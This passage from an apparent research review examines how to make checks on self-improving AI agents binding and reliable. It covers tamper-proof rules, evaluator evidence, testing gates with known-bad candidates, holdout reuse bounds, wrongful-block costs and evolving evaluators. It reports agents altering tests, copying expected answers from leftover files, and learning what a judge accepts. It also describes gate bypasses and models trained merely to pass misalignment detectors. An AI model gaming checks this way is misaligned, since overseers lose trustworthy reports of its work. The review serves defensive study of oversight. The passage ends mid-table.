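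That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The results range only from 23 to 28 matching codebases, and each comes from a single run. Senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model tuned to agree with them had rated the other 39, so the experiment mostly measured agreement with another model. Wahi acknowledges this and notes that it puts a language model in the position the paper argues against.

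A better reason not to treat the Teacher's approval as final is that the Optimizer sees the Teacher's objections when it revises a rejected patch. A patch that is approved on the third attempt may be an improvement, or the Optimizer may just have learned what this Teacher accepts. Wahi acknowledges this and limits the number of attempts, which reduces the problem without removing it.

### The system cannot edit the check

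Copilot's altered tests show why an agent must not be able to change the content of a check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a simple way to prevent this for code, in which the review software reads its rules from the version of the codebase that people have already accepted, not the proposed one. An agent may propose a change to the rules, but the old rules still apply to that proposal.

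Other designs also limit what the system can change. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a self-improving system that can rewrite many of its own parts but not the sealed measurement, its tasks or the release rule. Ordinary code supplies every number that affects a promotion. SEAL, the gate in the Atari experiments, also fixes the audit outside the agent and hides it, as Guo and colleagues require in their design conditions. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) presents a system whose developers write the acceptance tests before the feature. The system may make its own safety policy stricter, but a person has to approve any loosening.

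Meiklejohn's permit gate lacked this protection. Claude, the model behind the agents, wrote most of the ten fixes to the gate, each time in a new session. Meiklejohn reviewed and approved them, and later admitted treating sentences in a file as if they were constraints. One fix blocked every upload. Each upload regenerated the proof file, and the gate then rejected the upload because a file had changed.

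Read access can be as damaging as write access. In Wahi's early runs, agents could open files, and their working folders contained saved results from earlier evaluations. Some agents found the expected answers there and copied them, scoring 100% on 47 contract cases. After Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them, the score fell to 68.1%. On six sets of cases, runs with access to the answers always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

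A mistake in the test set exposed the cheating. One case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do, yet the agents passed it. Wahi now plants such impossible cases deliberately, calls them canaries, and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. Canaries can reveal cheating even when nobody anticipated the method, but an agent that recognised one could fail it on purpose.

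An agent that can't edit the rules it is checked against may still need to know them. PROCTOR's shared instructions allowed up to four edits and three new examples per patch, but the mechanical checks normally rejected anything over two edits or one example. The Optimizer had followed the instructions it was given, and Wahi attributes two of the 13 interventions to their mismatch with the checks.

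### The check has evidence of its own

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a goals feature in which a separate model decides when the work is finished. The user types a condition, such as that all the tests in a certain folder pass. According to Anthropic's documentation, the evaluator, usually a smaller model than the one doing the work, reads the condition and the conversation after each turn and classifies the goal as met, not yet met or impossible. If the goal is not yet met, Claude starts another turn, so the evaluator's verdict determines whether the work continues. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI, by contrast, lets the working model decide when it is done unless users add their own evaluator.

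The evaluator is separate from the worker but depends on it for evidence. It cannot run commands or open files, so it can use only what has appeared in the conversation. If Claude runs the tests, the evaluator can read their output, which is better evidence than Claude's claim alone. But Claude chose the command and may have edited the tests beforehand. If Claude merely writes that the tests pass, the evaluator cannot check the claim. The judges in Advani's study had the same difficulty.

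Anthropic advises users to write conditions that Claude's output can demonstrate. A good condition includes the proof required, such as a command that finishes without an error, and anything that must not change, such as the other test files. For stronger evidence, a user can set up a Stop hook, which runs after every turn in every session it covers and can execute a script. The script can run the tests itself, so it doesn't have to rely on what Claude included in its output.

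The goals feature also blocks less than it may seem to. A verdict of "not yet met" keeps Claude working but does not undo any edits, and Claude Code postpones the evaluation while background tasks are running. These choices are reasonable in a tool for keeping a session going, but a developer who used it to decide which changes to accept would need another check after it.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write checks for agents' work. If a requirement showed up in the final state of the environment, such as a database, the models were told to base the check on that state, even if the conversation contradicted it. An agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

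In one of their examples, a bank customer asks about a card. In the correct run, the agent asks for identity details and logs the verification in the database. The researchers made a second version by removing only the logging step. A check written without the rule passed both versions because it also accepted the conversation as proof of verification. A check written with the rule passed only the correct version. The conversation is still needed to check requirements that leave no trace in the database, such as asking the customer to confirm before issuing a refund.

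### Rejection restores the incumbent, and overrides leave a record

A rejection that leaves the candidate in place changes little, as in the early version of Park and Choi's sign-up experiment.

Undoing a change should not require new approval. When Wang and Qi's loop had no saved copy, it tried to undo a change by writing a new edit, which had to pass the same gate that had approved the change. The gate rejected all three such edits in their test.

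Meiklejohn ran into the same problem during an outage. An agent had added a small animation, and a coding error in it left every page of the app blank while people were trying to use it during a live concert. The change had a valid permit and passed the tests, which ran while the page was still loading, before the crash. Reversing it the normal way meant going through the permit gate and the automated tests, which would have taken about ten minutes. Meiklejohn bypassed them and restored older versions directly at the hosting service.

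The gate let the broken page through and then delayed the repair, so bypassing it was clearly right. But anyone with access to the hosting service, including an agent, could bypass the gate just as easily.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends planning for emergencies in which someone bypasses the check. Each bypass should leave a record of who was responsible, why they did it, what it covered, what evidence they had at the time and what has to happen next. Without a record, the check becomes optional whenever there is pressure. The paper also suggests that changing a threshold should need approval from someone not responsible for shipping the agent. A release review inside a company would need the same independence. Frequent overrides are a warning that either the check rejects too much good work or people have stopped taking it seriously.

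### Finding every route to acceptance

A system can have a binding check and still accept candidates by another route. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports this problem in an approval queue designed to hold certain actions until a person had decided on them. Scripts could bypass the queue when some of its components were missing.

To find such routes, the work recommends taking one change that the system recently accepted and following it from the first draft to deployment. At each step, one lists every result that could have settled the decision by itself, such as a test run, a judge's score or an approval label. For each of these results, the inventory records

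- who or what produces it;
- which files, inputs or stored data can affect it;
- who sets its threshold;
- whether the system learns the verdict and can try again;
- what evidence remains afterwards.

If one result can settle the decision alone, it needs a second observation that the system doesn't control. That second observation should catch a failure that the first would miss. Asking another model to repeat the same judgement adds little.

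For Wahi's prototype, the inventory would have listed one deciding result, the average error. The inputs that could affect it were the experts' ratings, the judge's instructions and the parser, including its default rating of 3. Nobody had thought of the default as part of the metric. Anyone who listed it would at least have had a chance to ask what would happen if the judge returned nothing usable.

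A single change follows only one route, so the inventory needs several examples, including an urgent fix and a change that somebody approved by hand. The method also shows only how the system is supposed to work, so finding out whether a rejection actually stops anything requires an experiment.

### Submitting candidates known to be bad

The most direct test of a gate is to give it candidates it should reject and count how many get through. For Wahi's prototype, a judge prompt with an empty rubric would have exposed the fault before the optimiser found it.

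Zhang and colleagues checked the official tests of several agent benchmarks. For each task, they started from a correct solution and made three other kinds of candidate: one that did nothing, near-misses that left out a step or got one value slightly wrong, and harmless variations that were still correct. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, the tests gave the right result for every candidate on only 89 of 146 tasks. On another 33, they rejected the candidate that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss. On average, they rejected only 53% of the near-misses for those 33 tasks. On 23 airline tasks, an agent that did nothing received full marks.

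Even carefully written tests had gaps. Zhang and colleagues took the programming benchmark whose tests they considered the strongest they had examined, and removed one block of changes at a time from each task's correct solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still received full marks.

A candidate meant to be bad may still be correct. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 solutions that the researchers had cut short or corrupted, but 34 of those 44 still met every requirement because the damage affected only something unimportant. Somebody therefore has to confirm that each bad candidate is actually bad. Testing a gate also requires correct variations, because a gate that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect result.

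Soni makes this kind of test permanent. Each automated check of a safety rule comes with deliberately broken versions of the system that the check must reject, and if it accepts one, the test suite fails. This guards against a check that has stopped working without anyone noticing. But the broken versions are variants of a simplified model of the system, which has 291 possible states in the central case, and they can represent only faults that somebody has thought of.

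A useful test of a gate needs quite a few bad candidates. A gate that lets through 5% of bad candidates has about a 5% chance of stopping 59 in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. Wang and Qi therefore say that showing a false acceptance rate of at most 5% requires at least about 59 separate bad cases, all rejected. Running one case four times doesn't count as four cases. In their data, all four false acceptances by a judge model came from a single task.

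The candidates should go through the full acceptance process in a copy of the system where they can do no harm. Running the test suite on them separately shows whether it returns the right verdict, but not whether that verdict has any effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends disabling each component the gate depends on, letting approvals expire, and trying other routes to acceptance, then checking what the system did. For judge models, Wang and Qi add a test that deletes the property the judge is supposed to assess and checks whether its score changes.

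Records of ordinary work give a rough idea of how often a negative verdict changes the outcome. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers changed the code in response to 60% of valid comments by human reviewers, but only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments by AI tools, depending on the tool. Most comments from these AI tools were therefore annotations, although the tools of 2025 were weaker than current ones.

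Records of check results can make a check look more decisive than it is. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that unmerged ones tended to have more failed checks. The failures may have led developers to reject the changes. But poor code also looks worse to a reviewer, as well as failing more checks, so developers might have rejected many of these changes without any checks.

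Known-bad candidates make it possible to separate the two explanations, by running the same set twice. In one run the system only records the check's verdicts, and in the other it enforces them:

outcomes changed = bad candidates accepted when recording − bad candidates accepted when enforcing

Suppose a check rejects 50 of 60 bad candidates. If the system only records the check's verdicts, it accepts 40 of the 60, because other checks and reviewers stop the rest. If it enforces the verdicts, it accepts 6. Enforcement therefore changes only 34 outcomes, because something else would have stopped the other 16 rejected candidates anyway. If the system accepts the same number either way, the check is only an annotation for these candidates, however many it rejects.

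A good result holds only for the setup that produced it. Wang and Qi recommend repeating their test whenever the judge model, its prompt or the request format changes, because the same gate worked in some of their configurations and returned a constant score in others.

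## What does it cost to let a check decide?

Letting a check decide has drawbacks even when the check works as intended. Each verdict gives the system a little information about the hidden test, and after enough verdicts a candidate's score may overstate how good the candidate is. The check will also block some good work. For some checks these drawbacks are too serious, and it makes more sense to record the verdict without letting it affect the decision.

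### How a hidden test wears out

Suppose that a hidden test has n cases, each with a score from 0 to 1, and that a candidate's test score is its average over them. Its true score is the average it would get over an unlimited supply of similar cases. If the choice of candidate has nothing to do with the test, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the two scores are likely to differ:

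Pr(|test score − true score| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

In a loop, the system has already adapted to earlier verdicts on the same cases, so the inequality no longer applies directly. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, get round this by counting histories. After k pass-or-fail verdicts, the system can have seen at most 2^k different sequences. Each sequence leads to one particular next candidate, and in principle one could list all these candidates before drawing any test cases. The inequality holds for each candidate on the list, so the chance that any of them has a test score off by more than ε is at most 2^k times as large. Setting this to δ and solving for ε gives

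error ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ

The table shows the bound for 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05.

| Rounds | Same cases, pass or fail only | Same cases, score to two decimals | 1,000 fresh cases each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

A score with two decimals has 101 possible values, so it reveals as much as six or seven verdicts. If each round uses fresh cases, the error hardly grows, because old verdicts give no information about the new cases, but 100 rounds then take 100,000 cases. Anyone who has that many may do better to run all of them in every round and reveal only the verdict. This lowers the bound for 100 rounds to 0.02 but takes a hundred times as much computation.

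The bound assumes that the cases are independent random samples of the work that matters, that the system has never seen them, and that it learns nothing about them except the verdicts. The last assumption fails if the system sees an error message, or if a developer reads the failed cases and gives it a hint. The bound covers only sampling error, so if the test measures the wrong thing, even the true score is wrong.

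Within these assumptions, the bound covers even a system that exploits every verdict as well as possible, and real systems usually do less damage. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) notes that studies of the image collection ImageNet and the competition site Kaggle found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts, even though researchers had reused the test data many times.

Very small tests can quickly become unreliable with repeated use, however. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), a loop used the same 20 questions to generate changes and to decide which ones to keep. The average gain on those questions reached 24 points over five runs, but the gain on 100 separate test questions was smaller.

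Using new test cases in every round makes the scores less biased but doesn't necessarily improve the result. When Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, with three runs, the final gain was no higher. They suggest that reusing a test can make a loop less likely to replace its current version, because a lucky score is hard to beat. This protects against bad candidates but may also keep out some good ones.

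### Revealing less

Instead of collecting more cases, one can reveal less about the ones already there. Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout for this purpose. (A holdout is data that an analyst sets aside for testing.) The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout only through a program, Thresholdout, which works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
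2. The program compares its average on the training data with its average on the holdout.
3. If the two are close, the program returns the training figure, which the analyst already knew.
4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the holdout figure with some random noise and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

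The analyst learns little about the holdout until they overfit the training data. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them use any of the budget.

Dwork and colleagues showed the danger of an ordinary holdout using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points. On other data with a few useful attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout.

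This experiment also shows that the counting argument's bound can be far above the actual error. The experiment in effect used the ordinary holdout to answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions, one for each attribute. The bound for that many questions is 0.59, and the actual error was about 0.13.

Blum and Hardt (2015) studied the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder*. Contestants in these competitions submit predictions many times and see a score each time. On an ordinary leaderboard, a contestant who knows nothing about the task can climb by submitting random answers, keeping the sets that score better than chance, and combining them by majority vote. The resulting score can exceed the contestant's true accuracy by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples used for scoring.

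Their mechanism, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.01, a score between 0 and 1 can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This keeps the number of possible score histories small, so the error grows no faster than (log k/n)^(1/3). When Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 4,000 hidden labels, it badly inflated scores on the ordinary leaderboard but hardly affected those on the Ladder.

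The two leaderboards were almost the same on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, because there had been little overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who use the test only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best already behave like the Ladder.

A gate in a self-improvement loop can get a similar benefit if it accepts few candidates. Suppose a gate gives up to 100 verdicts but closes after the fifth acceptance. The number of possible histories is then about 79 million instead of 2^100, and the bound for 1,000 cases falls from 0.19 to 0.10. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting in a second method, SparseValidate. SEAL, the gate in the Atari experiments, has no such limit on acceptances, but it keeps its audit scores secret, which seemed to help. Guo and colleagues require this secrecy so that the score does not become a new target.

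Parallel agents can undo these savings. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. A hundred copies of an agent that share what they learn would present the same problem, so a developer should count all their verdicts toward one total.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns the counting argument into an acceptance rule for self-improving agents, called REUSE. The only feedback to the loop is which candidate the rule accepted, if any. The rule divides a total error probability α, such as 5%, among all the comparisons that any history could lead to, so that with probability at least 1 − α every accepted candidate is a real improvement.

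The drawback is that the rule requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. Suppose α = 0.05, with eight candidates per round and 2,000 test cases, and candidate and incumbent get different results on a tenth of those cases. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the rule can reliably detect a gain of about 2.7 percentage points in the first round. By round 100, after five acceptances, the gain has to be about 6.9 points to be reliably detected.

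The test of REUSE used a loop in which a small language model adjusted a program that predicts types of forest cover, with 30 runs of 200 rounds at each of two test sizes. Under other acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements, while under REUSE none were. But final performance was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives, so REUSE did not produce a better program. That agrees with Hu and Tang, whose stricter rules also did no better than keeping whatever scored higher. The main benefit of such a rule may be that people can trust the reported progress.

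### Selecting with a check and training against it

A check becomes unreliable much faster when developers use it to train the candidates than when they use it only to select among finished ones. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 Alignment Forum post by Matt MacDermott, explains this with a hypothetical detector of misaligned models, which are models with goals their developers did not intend. In the example, 10% of the developers' training ideas produce an aligned model, and the detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

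Suppose that the developers run the detector only at the end, throw away any model that fails, and start again with another idea chosen at random. Among the models that pass, the share of aligned ones is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Now suppose the developers penalise the model during training whenever it fails the detector. In the example, a misaligned model that fails needs only a small change to pass, so training would probably make that change and leave the model's goals unchanged. Nearly every model would then pass, and about 10% would be aligned. Selection takes more training, since only 18% of models pass and the developers need between five and six training runs on average.

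The 50% figure depends on every attempt being a fresh random draw. As MacDermott acknowledges, developers normally use earlier results to choose what to try next, which is a step towards training against the test. An agent that revises a rejected candidate until it passes goes further. The example also assumes a fairly good detector and a reasonable supply of good ideas. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the rest, selection raises the aligned share to only 2%.

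A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that neither approach always wins. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × Pr(pass if aligned) / Pr(pass if misaligned)

Training against the detector usually lowers the last ratio, but it may also raise the odds that a model is aligned before it is tested. If it increased the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers would be better off than with selection, even if the detector then passed every model. This matters most to developers who can afford only one or two runs. The reply also recommends using good detectors on throwaway runs to find out which training methods work, which seems a better use of several runs than drawing at random from the same list each time.

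Both posts argue from invented numbers, but experiments support the warning about training. They also suggest that the kind of error a check makes matters more than how often it is wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model that learned to write explanations with citations while a flawed verifier set its reward and an exact one scored it separately. One kind of flaw did no harm, but after 150 steps with a verifier that had another kind, that verifier gave the model 0.94 on held-out examples, while the exact score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67.

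In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters trained on school mathematics. When the reward was wrong at random 10% of the time, the model still improved 91% as much as it did with correct rewards in one run, and 106% as much in the other. When the reward checked only the format of the answer, the model got the format right 97% of the time but improved only about a third as much as it did with correct rewards. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but a model can learn to exploit a consistent error.

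Selection with an imperfect check can still work reasonably well. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality achieved about half the gain of a perfect verifier when selecting from 4,096 candidates. Real errors may be less regular than those in the simulation, but some do no harm. For example, a check that overrates every candidate by the same amount still ranks them correctly (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

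### Blocking good work

A check that seems accurate can block more good changes than bad ones when most changes are good. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 5% are bad, and a check blocks 80% of the bad changes and 10% of the good ones. It stops 40 bad changes and 95 good ones. Blocking is then worthwhile only if letting a bad change through does more than 95/40, or about 2.4, times as much harm as blocking a good one.

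In general, let b be the share of changes that are bad, s the share of bad changes that the gate blocks and f the share of good changes that it blocks. Blocking pays if

cost of a bad change / cost of a wrongful block > (1 − b)f / (bs)

| Bad changes | Bad ones blocked | Good ones blocked | Result per 1,000 changes | Blocking pays if a bad change costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 40 bad and 95 good blocked | 2.4 wrongful blocks |
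| 1% | 80% | 10% | 8 bad and 99 good blocked | 12.4 wrongful blocks |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 40 bad and 19 good blocked | 0.5 wrongful blocks |

The same gate becomes harder to justify as the agent improves, because there are fewer bad changes to stop. The calculation should count only the bad changes that no other check or reviewer would have stopped. People may also disagree about which blocks are wrongful, as with the judge that blocked the removal of email confirmation from the sign-up pages.

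Making a check stricter requires a separate calculation from deciding to use it at all. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested a guard model that assigns a response level to each action an agent takes, to prevent harmful ones. When the guard blocked only actions at the highest level, 19.6% of attacks succeeded and 3.6% of harmless episodes were blocked. When it blocked actions at level 2 or higher, 3.2% of attacks succeeded, but 14.6% of harmless episodes were blocked. If 5% of episodes were attacks, the lenient setting would be worth using over no guard even if a successful attack did slightly less harm than a wrongful block. The strict setting would stop about 8 more attacks per 1,000 episodes but block about 105 more harmless ones, so switching to it would be justified only if an attack did at least about 13 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

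### What happens after a wrongful block?

The harm from a wrongful block depends largely on whether the agent can still finish the job. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a defence against manipulated agents blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of these cases the agent went on to do what was authorised. The defence also blocked nine authorised actions, and none of those tasks ended with the authorised result. These numbers are small and come from one setting.

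Guards differ a good deal in how often they block harmless work and how often agents recover from a block. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared two guards on agents that use software tools. One blocked something in 2.6% of harmless episodes, and 91.7% of all episodes with a block still ended in the correct state. For the other, the figures were 24.7% and 64.6%. Some blocks in harmless episodes were justified because the agent had acted before getting the customer's confirmation.

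Telling an agent why its action was blocked seems to help it complete tasks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that checks each action against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the guard and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard gave a bare refusal and to 70.9% when it gave a reason, though only the larger fall was statistically significant. One model did 4.4 points better with the guard and another did 6.5 points worse.

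Giving reasons for a block conflicts with the advice on hidden tests, because a reason reveals more than a bare verdict. This hardly matters for a check that enforces a written policy, since the agent is supposed to know the policy. For a test that relies on hidden cases, each explanation makes wrongful blocks less harmful but also shortens the test's useful life.

Reviewing blocked actions a second time can also reduce mistakes. In *Parallax* (2026), a guard at its strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, 14 of them because a classifier had been trained on text unlike the actions it was judging. Sending the affected kinds of action to another evaluator instead reduced the number blocked from 18 to zero, though 50 actions are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several per cent. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*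 (2026) reports a smaller improvement. Letting approved exceptions stand and having a reasoning model review the remaining alarms cut the share of harmless tasks blocked from 32.9% to 19.7%. Each review typically added a delay of 3.6 seconds.

When a check in a self-improvement loop wrongly blocks a change, the loop loses a possible improvement, and usually nobody notices. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an experiment that scored both rejected and accepted candidates on separate tasks. Only two candidates passed validation, although a substantial share of all candidates reached the target on the separate tasks. Many of those may have reached it by luck. Retests of three of the most promising candidates confirmed an improvement of at least 5.6 points for one that validation had rejected.

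### A verifier that stayed advisory

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a check that would have been a very poor gate. In the paper's system, agents propose that a task is complete, and a main verifier decides whether to accept the proposal. A second, rule-based verifier ran only in shadow mode, so its verdicts on the same work were recorded but did not affect whether the work was accepted.

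On the 1,548 cases with a comparable final outcome, the second verifier's rules agreed with the outcome 98.6% of the time. But if it had been used as a gate, it would have blocked 518 of the full 2,044 cases, and only two of those blocks would have been right. Blocking 516 good completions to stop two bad ones would have been worthwhile only if a bad completion did at least 258 times as much harm as a wrongful block. The main verifier had probably already caught the two bad cases, in which case the second one would have stopped nothing new.

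None of the 1,526 cases the verifier approved was a known failure, but this is weak evidence because only two cases in the whole sample should have been blocked. A verifier that catches only 22% of bad cases would still have about a 5% chance of catching both. The final outcomes also came from the system's own records, not an independent review, so some of the 516 objections may have been justified.

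Nguyen and Tran kept the verifier advisory, which seems the right decision. Because it had only been recording, they found out how bad it was with almost no downside. To measure its blocking properly, they would want a targeted sample of blocked cases from real work, reviewed by people who do not know the verifier's verdict.

### Why leave some checks as records?

If a check only records its verdicts at first, people can measure its mistakes before those mistakes do any harm. *AgentPolicyForge* compared thresholds using saved predictions, without running any model again. Recording also lets people see whether the candidates the check would have stopped actually work, which they can't find out once it blocks them.

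A check that the loop never uses also gives a better estimate of progress. Hu and Tang found that keeping 64 questions out of selection was enough to remove the average bias in a loop's reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. On Wahi's largest set of cases, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones, which is fairly good evidence of a real improvement. Most of the other holdouts had only four to eight cases, so one case moved the score by 12 to 25 points and the holdout could reveal only large failures.

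A check can become less reliable even if its score is only recorded. If developers look at the score after every round and use it to choose the next experiment, they pass information about the test into the loop, even though no rule mentions the score. They have to keep a reserve check hidden from themselves as well as from the agent, or limit how often they look at its score.

A reserve check is wasted effort if nobody would ever act on it, but developers can use it once, to decide whether to accept the result of a whole run, and treat a failure as a reason to stop and investigate. After a single verdict on 1,000 cases, the bound on the error is still below 0.05. It makes sense to keep the most trustworthy checks for this and let the loop use checks that take less effort to run every round, provided that the reserve checks can catch failures the others miss.

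While a check only records, bad changes go through. In the worked example, the gate would have stopped 40 bad changes in every 1,000. For an action that nobody can reverse, such as deleting the only copy of some data, it may be better to let the check block from the start, even if many of its blocks are wrong.

### Moving from recording to blocking

For most other checks, a developer can give the check more power as the evidence for it improves. One reasonable order is the following:

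1. Run the check on saved cases already known to be good or bad. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of this kind in which safety monitors flagged about 70% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. If 5% of runs were attacks, such monitors would block about eight harmless runs for every attack they stopped, which is a good reason not to let them block yet.
2. Record verdicts on live work. Reviewers who cannot see the verdicts then judge a random sample of the cases the check flagged and of those it passed. Looking only at flagged cases would reveal the false alarms but not the failures that the check missed. To show with 95% confidence that the check blocks fewer than 1% of good changes, reviewers need about 299 good changes without a single block.
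3. Let a negative verdict hold the candidate until a person decides. The developer now learns how often reviewers overturn the verdict and whether they can keep up. In the worked example they would have to look at 135 changes per 1,000 and release 95 of them, and people who release most of what they see may start to approve everything.
4. Let the check block on its own, but only for kinds of change where the measured error rates and the likely costs clearly favour blocking.

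One system can use several of these responses at once. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent whose gate automatically rejects a candidate if its score falls by more than 0.03 (an allowance for noise) or if it costs more than 1.5 times as much to run as the incumbent. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the gate holds the candidate for a person to review. A gain that large may be real, but it may also mean that the agent has found a flaw in the test.

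After a check starts to block candidates, developers should keep sending a random sample of the blocked ones to reviewers, or test the sample where it can do no harm. Otherwise the rate of wrongful blocks could rise without anyone noticing, especially as the agent improves and bad candidates become rarer. They should also decide in advance how many verdicts can be based on the hidden cases before those cases need replacing, because people have little reason to stop and replace them while the loop is making good progress.

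## Can the evaluator improve together with the system it judges?

An evaluator can improve along with the system it judges, as long as something outside both decides when to replace the evaluator. The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 search method that tests new judge models on labelled cases before letting them replace the old ones. The gains that ordinary tests can confirm are small, and the largest gain is based on ratings from other models.

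A fixed benchmark no longer separates good candidates from bad ones once nearly all of them pass. Some work has no benchmark at all. Writing a new paper, for example, has no answer key, although a paper reviewer can be checked against past decisions to accept or reject papers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) argues that these limits hold back self-improving systems. In one of the paper's runs, a fixed reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of a writing agent's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer guide the search.

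### A benchmark that stayed outside

The idea behind these systems goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003), a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Today's AI agents can't produce such proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses test results instead. Its coding agent edits its own tools and working methods, but not the underlying language model. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive, and a version's benchmark score affects how often the search builds on it. The agent can't change the benchmark or the way the search chooses versions.

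After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best version also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark this run had never used, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. So a fixed outside benchmark can support a large improvement that carries over to other tasks. It probably helped that the agent modifies itself by programming, so a programming benchmark measured roughly the ability it needed.

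### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

The Red Queen hypothesis in biology holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. In the method of Iacob and colleagues, the agents and their evaluators both change, as follows:

1. The search starts from a workspace with agents that do the work, evaluators that judge it, and a meta-agent that edits the code of both. The meta-agent can also edit itself, but not the software that does the scoring.
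2. The software freezes one evaluator for a period called an epoch. Until the epoch ends, this evaluator judges all the work, so every agent faces the same standard.
3. Meanwhile, the meta-agent's edits produce challengers to the frozen evaluator. The software scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with human or objective labels, such as papers with known accept-or-reject decisions.
4. At the end of the epoch, the software compares the challengers with the incumbent. A challenger takes over only if its estimated score is higher, and the incumbent wins ties.
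5. If the evaluator changes, the software erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the work itself, along with results that did not involve the old evaluator, and has old work judged again only when the search returns to it.

The fourth step uses a deliberately cautious estimate of the evaluator's score. After S right and F wrong verdicts, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes the score's plausible values. An evaluator with 8 right out of 10 gets about 0.53, and one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73, so a short lucky streak is not enough to win.

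Erasing the old scores matters because an agent that a lenient evaluator had scored too highly could otherwise stay ahead of better ones. In a run without erasure, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents (the rank correlation between the old and new orders was at least 0.90), so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

### What the guarantee covers

Let Q(e) be evaluator e's exact score on the whole anchor, and b(e) the estimate that the software uses. The quantity η is a limit on the error in these estimates, so that every b(e) lies within η of Q(e). Since the new evaluator has the highest estimate,

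Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(best) − η ≥ Q(best) − 2η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

where "best" is the candidate with the highest exact score. The new evaluator can therefore be worse than the old one, but by no more than 2η.

The cautious estimate can make η fairly large. If an anchor has 100 cases and an evaluator gets 80 right, its exact score is 0.80 and its cautious estimate is 0.73. Then η is at least 0.07, and the guarantee allows a fall of 14 percentage points. The real risk is probably smaller, because the formula lowers the estimates of equally tested candidates by similar amounts and so keeps them in the right order. If the software scored every candidate on the whole anchor and compared the exact scores, every replacement would score higher on the anchor than the evaluator it replaced.

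Q measures only how well an evaluator does on the labelled cases. The guarantee therefore says nothing about work that differs from them.

### Results against a fixed evaluator

Iacob and colleagues' baseline runs the same kind of search but keeps its evaluators fixed. The table gives the best agent from each search.

| Task | Baseline | Evolving evaluator | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
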